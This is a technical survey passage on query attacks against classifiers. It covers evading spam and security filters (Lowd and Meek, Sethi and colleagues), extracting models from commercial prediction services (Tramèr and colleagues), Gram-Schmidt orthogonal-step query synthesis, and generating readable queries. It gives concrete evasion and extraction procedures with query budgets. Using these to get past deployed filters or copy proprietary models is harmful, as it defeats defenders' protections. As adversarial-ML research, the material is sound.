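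Baum and Lang's method finds boundary points close together and solves for all the weights at once. Lowd and Meek measure each weight separately over a longer distance, so small errors in locating a crossing matter less. But their method requires the boundary to be flat over that distance, which is true of a halfspace but not of most networks. The victim must also accept unrealistic inputs. In the example, the second feature has a value of −0.375, which is impossible if it counts how often a word appears in an email. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that free choice of feature values is an idealisation. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues list attacks without this freedom as an open problem, because some feature vectors don't correspond to any real object.

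### Features that are only on or off

Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, so each feature is either 0 or 1. A line search is impossible because there are no values in between to bisect. Adding or removing a word changes the label only if the rest of the message already has a score close enough to the threshold.

Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a word can ever change the label is NP-complete. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above a threshold, three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, and a fourth has a weight of 0.5. With a threshold of 12, the fourth word can change the label, because a message containing the words with weights 3 and 9 scores exactly 12 and passes, and adding the fourth word gets it blocked. With a threshold of 13, the fourth word never changes the label, because no combination of the other three adds up to 13. Deciding whether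 it can therefore means deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, a standard hard problem.

The spammer can still find a passing message close to z without learning the weights, as long as every word change counts equally. The spammer starts from the passing message, which may differ from z in hundreds of words. At each step, the spammer tries to undo one difference or replace two with a single new one, and keeps the result if it still passes. When no such step works, the message has at most twice as many differences from z as the closest possible passing message.

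The factor of 2 comes from the swaps. Suppose z gets through only if its score falls by at least 12 points, and three changes can achieve this. At least one of the three must be worth 4 points or more. Now suppose the spammer's current message has seven changes and can't do without any of them. Then any six are worth less than 12 points in total, so the two weakest are worth less than 4 points together. Replacing those two with the 4-point change gives a cheaper message that still passes, so the search couldn't have stopped at seven. (The full proof also covers the case where the message already includes the 4-point change.)

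### Results on spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by the recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 on/off features and blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer didn't know the full set of features and worked from a list of English words. Lowd and Meek ran an optimised version of the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

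| Word list | Filter | Median word changes | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
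| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

Even the worst results needed only 50% more changes than the minimum, while the theory allows 100% more. Shortening the word list to 1,000 words cut the median number of queries by a factor of about ten and added only a few changes to the message. The naive Bayes filter took more changes to evade because it had fewer large weights.

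These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because the attack never found a sign witness. At that stage, the attack could only swap words in the message body, and other features sometimes determined the label. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of starting messages would usually solve this.

Lowd and Meek describe the query counts as reasonable, but whether they are depends on the word list. At one test email per second, the median attack on naive Bayes with the full dictionary takes three days, and the longest takes 75 days. A mail provider could easily notice the attack or retrain its filter in that time. The median attack on the maximum entropy filter with common words takes less than three hours, which seems more practical. Lowd and Meek add that a spammer who knows the domain could succeed with far fewer queries.

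### Evading a filter with a curved boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the problem to classifiers with one convex class. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear classifiers, whose classes are halfspaces, and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere.

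Suppose the blocked region is convex and every feature costs the same to change. In two dimensions, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input z. With d features, the shape has 2d corners, each of which differs from z by C in a single feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the victim blocks them all, it also blocks everything inside the shape, because the blocked region is convex, so evasion must cost more than C. If the victim allows any corner, evasion costs at most C.

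The attacker can therefore bisect on C. With 100 features, initial bounds that differ by a factor of 1,000 and a tolerance of 10%, this takes seven rounds of at most 200 queries each, or at most 1,400 in total. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that searches deeper along one direction before checking the others, which reduces the worst-case number of queries. For halfspaces, this version needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method.

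The attack finds a slightly altered sample that the victim lets through, without exploring most of the boundary. This saves many queries, because learning a general convex boundary can take a number of queries exponential in d. The attack works less well when the victim lets the convex region through, as the spherical anomaly detector does. The diamond can then touch that region in the middle of a face, where there is no corner to query. The best algorithm that Nelson and colleagues knew of for this case needs on the order of d⁵ queries, or ten billion for 100 features.

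### Copying a classifier from labels alone

Tramèr and colleagues returned to the goal of copying the whole classifier. They showed that an attacker who sees confidence scores can extract a logistic regression model in d + 1 queries, then tested whether hiding the scores would prevent extraction.

These label-only experiments are separate from their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's live services, which returned more than labels. The Amazon attack used confidence scores to solve for a model's weights, and took between 278 and 1,485 queries. The BigML attack copied a decision tree in 1,150 queries by using each combination of label and confidence score to identify a leaf. Both attacks used bisection to look for changes in the confidence score as well as the label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later copied decision trees from labels alone. On the two largest of their four problems, this took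 about 13 times as many queries as the attack with leaf identifiers.

For labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues first tried Lowd and Meek's line searches, which measure a halfspace's weights directly. They then tried three more general strategies, which train a copy on the victim's answers:

- Uniform retraining queries random inputs.
- Line-search retraining bisects between inputs to find points close to the victim's boundary, then trains the copy on all the labelled points. This generalises Lowd and Meek's attack to victims with other kinds of boundary.
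- Adaptive retraining starts with random queries and trains a first copy. In each later round, it picks new points along the copy's boundary, where the copy is least certain, asks the victim to label them and retrains.

On logistic regression models with two classes, Lowd and Meek's attack needed about 2,050 queries on average, or 50 for each unknown parameter in the model. Adaptive retraining reached over 99% agreement with the target model using 827 queries. It did worse than Lowd and Meek's attack when there were enough queries to run a line search on every feature. With fewer queries it did better, because it has a usable copy after the first round, while Lowd and Meek's attack can't estimate a feature's weight until it has searched along that feature.

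Adaptive retraining also works with some interfaces that defeat Lowd and Meek's attack. Some services convert inputs into features themselves, for example by turning a choice between five categories into five on/off features, so the attacker can't freely vary a single feature as Lowd and Meek's attack requires. Tramèr and colleagues found that this restriction made little difference to adaptive retraining.

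The other victims needed more queries or had no exact attack:

| Victim | Average queries, labels only | Agreement on test inputs | Average queries with confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 827 | over 99% | 41 |
| Logistic regression, three or more classes | 26,000 | over 99.9% | 260 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 108,200 | 99.2% | 5,410 |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 2,050 | over 99% | no scores available |

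The levels of agreement differ, so the rows aren't exactly comparable, but hiding the scores clearly made extraction more expensive, though still affordable. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time, so 827 queries cost about eight cents and 108,200 cost about $11. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a network this way would cost less than paying for predictions, but a spammer or an intruder might still find it worthwhile.

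Searching for the victim's boundary didn't always help. With three or more classes, line-search retraining did no better than random queries. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this is because it splits its searches among several boundaries. Each bisection step also uses a query, and the last few steps of a search label nearly identical inputs. Locating the boundary that precisely helps an attacker who solves for weights, as Baum and Lang did, but probably helps much less in training a copy. For neural networks, neither line-search nor adaptive retraining did much better than random queries at the budgets tested.

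### Kernel machines and cheaper queries

A support vector machine (SVM) with a kernel is a halfspace in a different set of features, which the kernel computes from the input. Its boundary is flat in this feature space but can be curved in the original one. Tramèr and colleagues suggested extending Lowd and Meek's attack to polynomial kernels by running it in the feature space. Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out that the attack may then require a query that doesn't correspond to any input.

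For example, suppose the input is a single number x and the kernel is quadratic. Leaving out a constant, the features are x² and √2·x. The input 0 becomes (0, 0) and the input 2 becomes (4, 2.83). No x produces their midpoint, (2, 1.41), because the first feature requires x² = 2 and the second requires x = 1, so the attacker has no input to send to the victim. The attacker also can't change one feature at a time, since x² can't change while x stays the same.

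Baum and Lang's approach suggests a way around this, which is to bisect between real inputs. Each boundary point found this way gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, even though the boundary is curved. The drawback is that a quadratic kernel with 100 input features has 5,151 weights, so the attacker needs about 5,150 boundary points.

This doesn't work for the more common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which has infinitely many features. An SVM with this kernel classifies an input by the sign of

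Σ αᵢ e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are training examples, the αᵢ are their weights and γ determines how quickly their influence fades with distance. Tramèr and colleagues copied these SVMs by retraining. They found γ by trying several values and keeping the one whose copy agreed best with the victim, which can reuse the same queries.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a way to choose inputs that needs fewer queries. The attacker first trains a copy on a few random labelled inputs. In each round, it generates a batch of random inputs and computes the copy's score for each, which is the value of the formula above before taking its sign. It sends the victim only the input whose score is closest to zero, then retrains the copy with the new label. This is much like pool-based selection, with generated inputs as the pool. Scoring them uses no queries, because the attacker runs the copy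 itself. Ten queries can therefore test ten different parts of the boundary, whereas bisecting on the victim would use all ten to locate one point to within a thousandth of the starting distance.

They reported that this method was 5 to 224 times as efficient as adaptive retraining on four data sets. On census data about income, it used 48 queries instead of 10,901, and accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. On the other three data sets, its copies made three to five times as many errors as those from adaptive retraining, so part of the reduction in queries came from accepting a worse copy. On medical data about diabetes, for example, it used 166 queries instead of 901, but accuracy fell from 98.5% to 94.8%.

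The query counts for adaptive retraining also look like a fixed budget rather than the smallest number the method needed, because they equal 100(d + 1) + 1 on all four data sets. Tramèr and colleagues had reached over 99% agreement on RBF SVMs with about half that budget on average.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from avoiding line searches. Tramèr and colleagues describe adaptive retraining as choosing points on the copy's boundary, which an attacker can find without querying the victim. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that it uses line search and that each step requires a query, which is true of a search for the victim's boundary. The improvement may also have come from retraining after every label. Adaptive retraining chooses a whole batch of queries using the same copy, so some of them may be redundant. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy would better show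 how many queries the new one saves.

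## 2015: bisection followed by orthogonal steps

Bisection finds one boundary point at a time, and an attacker who wants to copy a whole classifier needs points from many parts of the boundary. Baum and Lang found more points by repeating the search close to the first one, and Lowd and Meek by searching along each feature in turn. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search*, proposed a method that needs fewer queries. The learner bisects once, then takes steps at right angles to the line it just searched, using one query per step.

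The 2015 method was designed for a human labeller, not as an attack. The person labelled the nearest real example in place of each synthesised point, a substitution that isn't needed when a deployed classifier can label the point itself. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that any learning algorithm that synthesises its queries can serve as an extraction attack, and this one needs only hard labels.

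Wang and colleagues argued for the method mainly because it takes less computing time. Pool-based uncertainty sampling has to score every unlabelled example before it picks one, while their method works from the much smaller labelled set. On several real data sets it was much faster and performed about as well. The similar performance matters more to an attacker than the speed, but it is not evidence that the method needs fewer labels. The advantage for an attacker is that the method needs hardly any data to start with.

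### The procedure

Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, describe the procedure for two classes. The attacker has a budget of n queries, spends b of them on bisection and chooses a step length λ:

1. The attacker averages the positive inputs it already has to get a centroid z₊, and averages the negative ones to get z₋. These two points are the opposite pair.
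2. It queries the midpoint m = (z₊ + z₋)/2 and replaces whichever end has the same label. After b rounds, the gap between the ends has shrunk by a factor of 2^b.
3. It draws a random vector r and removes the part of r that lies along the pair's difference u = z₊ − z₋. The remainder is v = r − (⟨r, u⟩/⟨u, u⟩)u.
4. It rescales v to length λ and queries m + v.
5. It replaces the end that has the same label as m + v and returns to the third step with the new pair, until it has used all n queries.

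The formula in the third step is the Gram-Schmidt process, a standard way of making vectors perpendicular. The fraction ⟨r, u⟩/⟨u, u⟩ is the multiple of u that must be subtracted from r to leave a vector perpendicular to u. For example, if u = (0.25, 0) and r = (3, 2), the fraction is 0.75/0.0625 = 12. Subtracting 12u = (3, 0) from r leaves v = (0, 2), which is perpendicular to u.

The first step assumes that each centroid has the same label as the inputs it averages. This always holds for a halfspace, because both of its classes are convex, but it can fail for other classifiers. For example, if the positive inputs form a ring around the negative ones, both centroids may lie in the middle of the ring and get the label −1. An attacker can check the labels with two extra queries, and can always use two real inputs with different labels instead of the centroids.

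An attacker whose inputs all have the same label can't start the bisection. Englhardt and Böhm (2020), in *Exploring the Unknown*, raise this objection to earlier synthesis methods in general, and recommend searching outward from the known inputs, lengthening the steps until the label changes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes how an attacker can start without data, by picking a random input and a random direction and searching along that line for a change of label.

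### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the victim returns +1 when x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 1.3, and the opposite pair is (4, 0) and (0, 0). The attacker spends four queries on bisection and then takes one step with λ = 1:

| Query | Label | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +1 | 0.63 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |
| (1.5, 0) | +1 | 0.18 |
| (1.25, 0) | −1 | 0.04 |
| (1.375, 1) | +1 | 0.51 |

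Querying the four midpoints reduces the gap from 4 to 0.25 and leaves the pair (1.5, 0) and (1.25, 0). The midpoint of this pair, (1.375, 0), is 0.07 from the boundary. The pair lies along the horizontal axis, so the orthogonal step is vertical. It ends 0.51 from the boundary, further away than three of the four bisection queries. A step of 0.1 would have ended at (1.375, 0.1), only 0.11 from the boundary.

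The next step goes wrong in a different way. The new point is positive, so it replaces (1.5, 0), and the pair becomes (1.375, 1) and (1.25, 0). The line between them is nearly vertical, so an orthogonal step is nearly horizontal and goes across the boundary more than along it. With λ = 1, the step lands either at (2.30, 0.38), which is 1.07 from the boundary, or at (0.32, 0.62), which is 0.60 from it.

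### How far a step lands from the boundary

For a flat boundary, it is easy to work out where a step lands. Let w be the unit normal vector, and let s(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ − T be the signed distance of x from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Then

s(m + v) = s(m) + ⟨w, v⟩.

The first term is the error left by bisection, and the second is the drift that the step adds. Let θ be the angle between u and w. The vector w splits into a part of length cos θ along u and a part of length sin θ perpendicular to u. Since v is perpendicular to u, only the second part contributes to ⟨w, v⟩, so the drift is at most λ·sin θ in size. In the example, θ is 26.6 degrees and sin θ is 0.447. A step of 1 adds 0.447 to the midpoint's 0.067, which gives the 0.51 in the table.

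In two dimensions there are only two directions at right angles to u, and both have the maximum drift. With d features there are d − 1 perpendicular directions to choose from, and a random v spreads its length over all of them. The squares of its d − 1 components add up to λ², and no component is larger than the others on average, so each is typically about λ/√(d − 1). The typical drift is therefore

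λ·sin θ/√(d − 1).

This is a tenth of the worst case with 101 features, and about a 28th with the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image.

The Gram-Schmidt step therefore does less than it appears to. If the attacker skipped it and moved from m by a random vector of length λ, the typical drift would be λ/√d. Orthogonalising multiplies this drift by roughly sin θ. The reduction is useful if u points nearly the same way as w, but it is under 2% at an angle of 80 degrees. With many features, most directions run nearly parallel to any flat boundary, so almost any short step from a boundary point stays close to the boundary.

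The angle θ also tends to grow as the procedure continues. When m + v replaces one end, the new difference is v plus or minus half of u. If λ is much larger than the gap, this difference points almost entirely along v, and so along the boundary. This happened in the second step of the example, where θ rose from 27 to 56 degrees. The effect is serious with two features but matters little with hundreds, because the typical drift is at most λ/√(d − 1) at any angle.

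Each step also changes the gap from g to √(g²/4 + λ²), because u and v are at right angles. If the gap starts very small and λ = 1, it grows to about 1 after one step, 1.12 after two and 1.15 after three, and then stays there. So the first step loses the precision that the attacker gained from bisection, unless λ is small as well.

The errors don't accumulate, however. The attacker always replaces the endpoint whose label matches the new query's, so the two endpoints keep different labels and the boundary crosses the segment between them. Once the gap is no more than 1.15λ, the crossing is at most 0.58λ from the midpoint and, by Pythagoras, at most 1.15λ from the next query. This limit holds for a boundary of any shape and after any number of steps.

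### Curved boundaries

A step that follows a flat boundary will leave a curved one. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius R and the attacker moves a distance λ from a point on it, along the tangent. The new point is √(R² + λ²) from the centre, so its distance from the sphere is

√(R² + λ²) − R ≈ λ²/(2R).

For R = 5, a step of 1 lands about 0.1 from the boundary, and a step of 0.1 lands about 0.001 from it. Cutting λ tenfold reduces this error a hundredfold but the drift only tenfold. For boundaries that aren't spheres, R is the radius of curvature in the direction of the step.

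Curvature always pushes a query to the same side of the boundary, whereas drift can push it to either side. For example, a step tangent to a ball lands outside the ball in any direction. If the curvature term is much larger than the other two, nearly all the steps get the same label, and the attacker learns very little from them. The curvature term exceeds the typical drift when λ is greater than 2R·sin θ/√(d − 1). For θ near 90 degrees, this threshold is about a fifth of the radius with 101 features and a fourteenth with 784 pixels. An attacker doesn't know R, but a long run of identical labels is a good reason to shorten the steps.

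### Choosing b and λ

Further bisection is worthwhile only while the midpoint's error is larger than the drift. If the original gap is D, the midpoint's distance from a flat boundary after b queries is at most D·cos θ/2^(b+1). In the example, two queries reduce this to 0.447, which equals the drift from a step of 1, so the third and fourth queries achieved little. With λ = 0.1 the drift is only 0.045, and matching that would take five or six queries.

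The right b also depends on how the attacker will use the answers. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* points out that stopping the search at a finite precision leaves small errors in the extracted model, which a finer search reduces. The extra precision matters for computing weights, but an attacker who only wants to train a copy can usually stop much earlier.

A very small λ keeps the queries close to the boundary, but such queries can reveal little about its orientation. After the four bisection queries in the example, the attacker knows that the boundary crosses the horizontal axis between 1.25 and 1.5. The positive label at (1.375, 1) shows that at a height of 1 the boundary lies to the left of 1.375, so it can lean to the right by at most 0.125 per unit of height. If the attacker queries (1.375, 0.1) instead, the label is also positive, but the limit on the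 lean is 1.25 per unit, which is ten times looser. (The boundary actually leans to the left by 0.5 per unit.) The longer step rules out more of the possible orientations, even though it lands almost five times as far from the boundary.

Taking every orthogonal step from the same midpoint loses most of the advantage of bisection, however close to the boundary the steps land. Suppose the midpoint m lies exactly on a flat boundary with normal vector w. The label of m + v is then the sign of ⟨w, v⟩, which depends on the direction of v but not its length, so shorter steps would get the same labels. The attacker is in effect learning a halfspace from random directions, which takes on the order of d/ε labels instead of the d·log(1/ε) that repeated binary search needs.

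The chain of steps that Wang and colleagues proposed should do better than this, because each step starts from a new midpoint. If the two labels are about equally common, the midpoint moves about 0.58λ per step in a roughly random direction, so it is typically 0.58λ√k from where it began after k steps, or about 10λ after 300 steps. A query 10λ from the starting point but still within 0.1λ of the boundary constrains the boundary's orientation about ten times more tightly than one only λ from that point.

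A random walk explores the space slowly, though, and consecutive queries are always close together. Schumann and Rehbein saw this when they applied the procedure to sentences from film reviews. They represented the sentences as lists of 50 numbers, used the procedure to pick points in this space, and turned each point back into a sentence for a person to label as positive or negative. When they plotted the queries, the chain loosely followed one direction. They also tried a variant that takes only one orthogonal step, of random direction and length, before starting again.

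They compared six ways of choosing queries, with 500 labels each. The chain produced the least accurate classifier, and the variant with single steps was competitive with selecting real sentences. The same variant also came out ahead when they replaced each synthesised point with the closest real sentence. Unusable queries don't explain the chain's poor result, since the annotator skipped only 21% of its sentences, the lowest share of any method, and the labels were nearly balanced, with 1.2 positive for every negative. Poor spread along the boundary seems the most likely explanation. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three runs with a single annotator, but it agrees with the geometry.

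The range of valid inputs also limits λ. If every pixel must be between 0 and 1, a long step from a dark image will make some pixels negative. A service may reject such an input or clip the values back into range, and after clipping the step is no longer orthogonal to u. Schumann and Rehbein had a similar problem, because points far from the origin are unlike any that real sentences produce. They ended each chain once it was more than √50 (about 7.1) from the origin and started again with a newly trained classifier.

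### Bisecting again after each step

An attacker can recover the lost precision by running a new binary search after each step. In the example, the step to (1.375, 1) got a positive label, so the boundary is to the left. The attacker queries the points 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to the left of (1.375, 1), and the label changes between the last two, (0.875, 1) and (0.375, 1). Nine more queries narrow this gap from 0.5 to 0.001 and put the crossing at (0.8, 1). The first search needs twelve queries in all to narrow its gap from 4 to 0.001, which puts its crossing at (1.3, 0). The line through the two crossings is x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1.3, which is the victim's boundary.

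This takes 25 queries and estimates the orientation to within 0.001 radians. With a step of 0.1 instead of 1, the same searches could give an error up to ten times larger.

With more features, the attacker can make the calculation very simple by extending Gram-Schmidt. Besides removing the part of r that lies along u, it removes the parts that lie along all the earlier steps, so that every step is at right angles to every other. It takes each step from the same boundary point p₀ and then searches along u for the boundary. Let û be the unit vector along u, v̂ᵢ the unit vector along step i, and tᵢ the distance along û from the end of the step to the crossing. The move from p₀ to the new crossing is λv̂ᵢ + tᵢû. Both points are on the boundary, so the move is at right angles to w:

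λ⟨w, v̂ᵢ⟩ + tᵢ⟨w, û⟩ = 0.

Each search therefore gives one component of w as a multiple of ⟨w, û⟩. After d − 1 steps, the attacker has all of them, and w points in the direction of

û − (t₁/λ)v̂₁ − … − (t_(d−1)/λ)v̂_(d−1).

In the example, û = (1, 0), v̂₁ = (0, 1), λ = 1 and t₁ = 0.8 − 1.3 = −0.5, so the formula gives (1, 0.5), as expected. The method closely resembles Lowd and Meek's attack, but the directions are random rather than one per feature, and the attacker fixes the step length and measures how far the boundary has moved.

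At 13 queries per step, a halfspace with 100 features takes 99 × 13 + 12 = 1,299 queries. Each of the 99 ratios tᵢ/λ is off by at most 0.001, so together they change the direction of w by at most about 0.01. The number of queries rises if u is nearly parallel to the boundary, because the search along u then has to go a long way before it meets the boundary. (Other methods choose each query to halve the remaining uncertainty about w, as the two-dimensional search in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) does.)

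The extra searches are harder to justify for an attacker who wants to train a copy of a network, because the same 1,299 queries could label about 1,290 separate steps. Tramèr and colleagues also gained little from line searches on networks. Bisecting again seems worth the extra queries mainly when the boundary is flat over the length of a step and the attacker wants to solve for the boundary's weights.

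### Boundaries in several pieces

The discussion so far covers only the piece of boundary that the first search finds, but a classifier's boundary can have several pieces. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, and the victim returns +1 between 2 and 3 and above 7, and −1 elsewhere. The boundary is then the points 2, 3 and 7. Starting from 0 and 10, the attacker queries 5 and gets −1, then searches between 5 and 10 and converges on 7. The attacker discards the half from 0 to 5 because both ends have the same label, even though it contains the boundary points 2 and 3.

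With more features, the positive region between 2 and 3 becomes an island, a patch of one class surrounded by the other. Orthogonal steps stay near the boundary found with the first pair, so they reach an island only if a step happens to land in it. Englhardt and Böhm write that existing synthesis methods can't query in directions where they have no observations, which is slightly too strong for orthogonal steps because they go in random directions.

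No choice of queries fully solves this problem. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares halfspaces in the plane with intervals, which are classifiers that return +1 between two numbers and −1 elsewhere. A learner that synthesises its queries needs about log(1/ε) for halfspaces but on the order of 1/ε for intervals. It does no better on intervals than a learner that selects from a pool, because a short interval could be anywhere and a negative answer rules out little. Halfspaces are easier because neither class can be confined to a small region surrounded by the other.

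Islands get harder to find as the number of features grows. If each of ten features runs from 0 to 1, an island that spans half of each range fills only 1/1,024 of the space. An attacker who queries at random needs about 3,100 queries for a 95% chance of hitting it. With 20 features, they need about three million. Missing an island that small matters mainly if real inputs are concentrated there. An attacker with some real data has a much better chance of finding it, because they can start a search from any real input that the copy mislabels.

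Classifiers with more than two classes have several boundaries to find. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so with b = 10 the attacker would make 450 bisection queries before taking any orthogonal steps. The midpoint between two centroids may also belong to a third class, so that its label matches neither endpoint's. The attacker can handle this by treating all classes but one as a single opposing class, but the search may then end at the boundary with the third class instead of the intended one.

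### Orthogonal steps against a security filter

*Security Theater* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) adapted the procedure into an attack on classifiers that block malicious activity. The attacker knows which features the victim uses and what values they can take, but not the type of classifier or its training data. The attacker has a limited number of queries and sees only whether the victim accepts or rejects each input. Starting with at least one accepted and one rejected input, the attacker repeatedly picks a random pair of opposite inputs, uses Gram-Schmidt to generate new inputs near their midpoint, and trains a copy on the victim's decisions. The attacker then uses the copy to produce many inputs that the victim should accept.

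Choosing pairs at random instead of following one chain makes the queries more likely to reach different parts of the boundary, including separate pieces. But two randomly chosen inputs may be far apart, and their midpoint can then be far from the boundary.

Synthesised inputs cause little trouble in some of these settings. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, a longer version of the same work, give the example of a website that distinguishes people from bots by their mouse speed and how long they take to click. The midpoint between a person's values and a bot's is another speed and delay, which a script can easily produce.

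Sethi and colleagues report that on ten data sets, three of them from cybersecurity, victims with over 90% accuracy accepted more than 95% of the attack inputs on average. This figure covers their whole framework, including a simpler attack that makes small random changes to inputs the victim already accepts. Getting inputs accepted is also much easier than copying the victim. They point out that a rough linear copy of the boundary is good enough if the attacker sends many inputs and can tolerate some being blocked. The attack inputs also don't have to stay close to a particular malicious original, unlike those of Lowd and Meek's spammer. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the copy agrees with the victim near the boundary.

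Sethi and Kantardzic also tested the attacks against a blacklist, which blocks inputs similar to ones the defender has already caught. A blacklist can stop an attacker whose inputs all resemble each other, but it was ineffective against varied inputs generated using a copy. Spreading queries along the boundary therefore helps even an attacker who doesn't need an accurate copy, because it reveals more distinct ways of getting past the filter.

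## 2015 to 2026: making synthesised queries readable

Synthesised queries have to be readable if people label them, but not if an attacker sends them to a classifier. In 1992, Lang and Baum's labellers were given blurred images that they couldn't identify. Since 2015 researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem. All of them reduce control over where the query falls, and most also need a supply of real data.

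*Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) explains the problem by distinguishing the learner's feature space, where every input is a list of numbers, from the instance space of things people can recognise, such as photographs and sentences. Most feature vectors don't correspond to any real item. In the paper's image example, a program identifies flowers in black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Each picture is a list of 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ combinations, and nearly all of them look like static.

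Their text example uses a "bag of words", which records the words in a sentence but not their order. A vector containing only "man", "dog" and "cat" doesn't match any proper English sentence. "Man bites dog" and "Dog bites man" share a single vector, so the vector doesn't determine which sentence to show for labelling. Bisection can also produce fractional word counts. The midpoint between "good film" and "bad film" contains one "film", half a "good" and half a "bad".

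### Showing the nearest real item

*Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search*, by Wang and colleagues, avoids unreadable queries by showing the annotator the synthesised point's nearest neighbour in a pool of real unlabelled data. The label is as reliable as any other label for real data, but it belongs to the neighbour, which may not be near the boundary. The learner also needs a pool, which synthesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

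The substitute can be far away. Schumann and Rehbein used a pool of 1.2 million sentences, each represented by 50 numbers. If these numbers followed a standard normal distribution, a typical sentence would be about 7 units from the centre, and the nearest would be about 4 units from it. Halving the distance to the nearest sentence would take a pool more than a trillion times as large.

This does limited harm, because a move of 4 units in a random direction typically changes the distance from the boundary by only 4/√50, or about 0.57. The same geometry keeps orthogonal steps near a flat boundary. A randomly chosen sentence would typically be 1 unit from a boundary through the centre, so the substitute is still nearer, but only by a factor of about two. Bisection also stops working once the gap is small compared with the spacing of the pool, because successive midpoints then have the same nearest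 neighbour.

Wagner, Behrendt and colleagues (2024), in *SQBC*, used a language model in a similar way. The model wrote comments for and against a political proposal, and the learner compared each real comment with the most similar generated ones. If these were a mixture of "for" and "against", the real comment was probably hard to classify and worth labelling. They tested this on five questions from a Swiss voting-advice website, using existing labels in place of new ones. In some cases, labelling about 20% of the comments gave a better classifier than labelling all of them. The best results also used estimated labels for the remaining comments, so they weren't due to the selection method alone.

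### Generated images

Another approach is to search only among inputs that look real. *Generative Adversarial Active Learning* (Zhu and Bento, 2017) does this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator is trained to tell these images from real ones. Once G is good enough, almost any z should produce a plausible image.

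The learner then looks for the z that minimises

|⟨w, φ(G(z))⟩ + b|,

where φ computes the image's features and w and b describe the learner's current boundary. This expression is zero when the generated image lies exactly on the boundary. The learner adjusts z by gradient descent, shows the resulting images to a person, and retrains on the labels. It changes the pixels only through the generator, so it can't average two digits pixel by pixel as Lang and Baum did.

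Zhu and Bento tried the method on handwritten 5s and 7s, starting with 50 labelled images and adding ten at a time. They measured accuracy on digits from a different collection. A linear classifier trained on all 11,000 real images reached 70.44%. Their method did better with 350 images, and in a separate comparison it reached 76.42% with 250.

The method did much worse when the test digits came from the same collection as the training data, and its accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspect that the generator kept producing similar images near the same part of the boundary, whereas a learner that selects from a pool eventually uses up the images there and has to move on. The suspected problem resembles the one with long chains of orthogonal steps, where queries close to the boundary can still be too close to each other. When the test digits came from a different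 collection, adding a round of random selection after every five rounds of synthesis gave better results than either method alone.

The images also had to be simple. Zhu and Bento's labellers couldn't confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses, and the labellers skipped images they couldn't make out. Even the digit experiment relied on earlier labelling, because the generator was trained only on 5s and 7s, and separating those from the other eight digits takes labels.

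### Asking people to mark the boundary

In 2017, Huijser and van Gemert, in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, asked people for the boundary itself. Lang and Baum had made much the same request, but with blended pixels instead of images from a GAN. Huijser and van Gemert's GAN could also convert a real image into a point z, so the learner could work entirely in the generator's input space:

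1. The learner picks a real image that it is uncertain about.
2. It draws a line through that image's point, at right angles to its current estimate of the boundary.
3. It generates images at regular intervals along the line and displays them in a row, which might change gradually from a 0 to an 8.
4. A person marks where the class changes and also labels the original image.
5. The learner fits a new flat boundary that tries to classify the labelled images correctly and pass close to the marked points.

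Ten people each marked ten rows for each of three data sets. Huijser and van Gemert also compared classifiers trained on a person's ordinary labels with classifiers trained on both labels and boundary marks. The accuracies below are averages over the first ten queries, from 15 repetitions.

| Images | Rows with no visible change, out of 10 | Average deviation between people | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, labels and marks |
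|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 2 | 4 images | 85% | 88% |
| Street-number 0s and 8s | 1 | 1 image | 57% | 58% |
| Shoes and handbags | 5 | 9 images | 81% | 82% |

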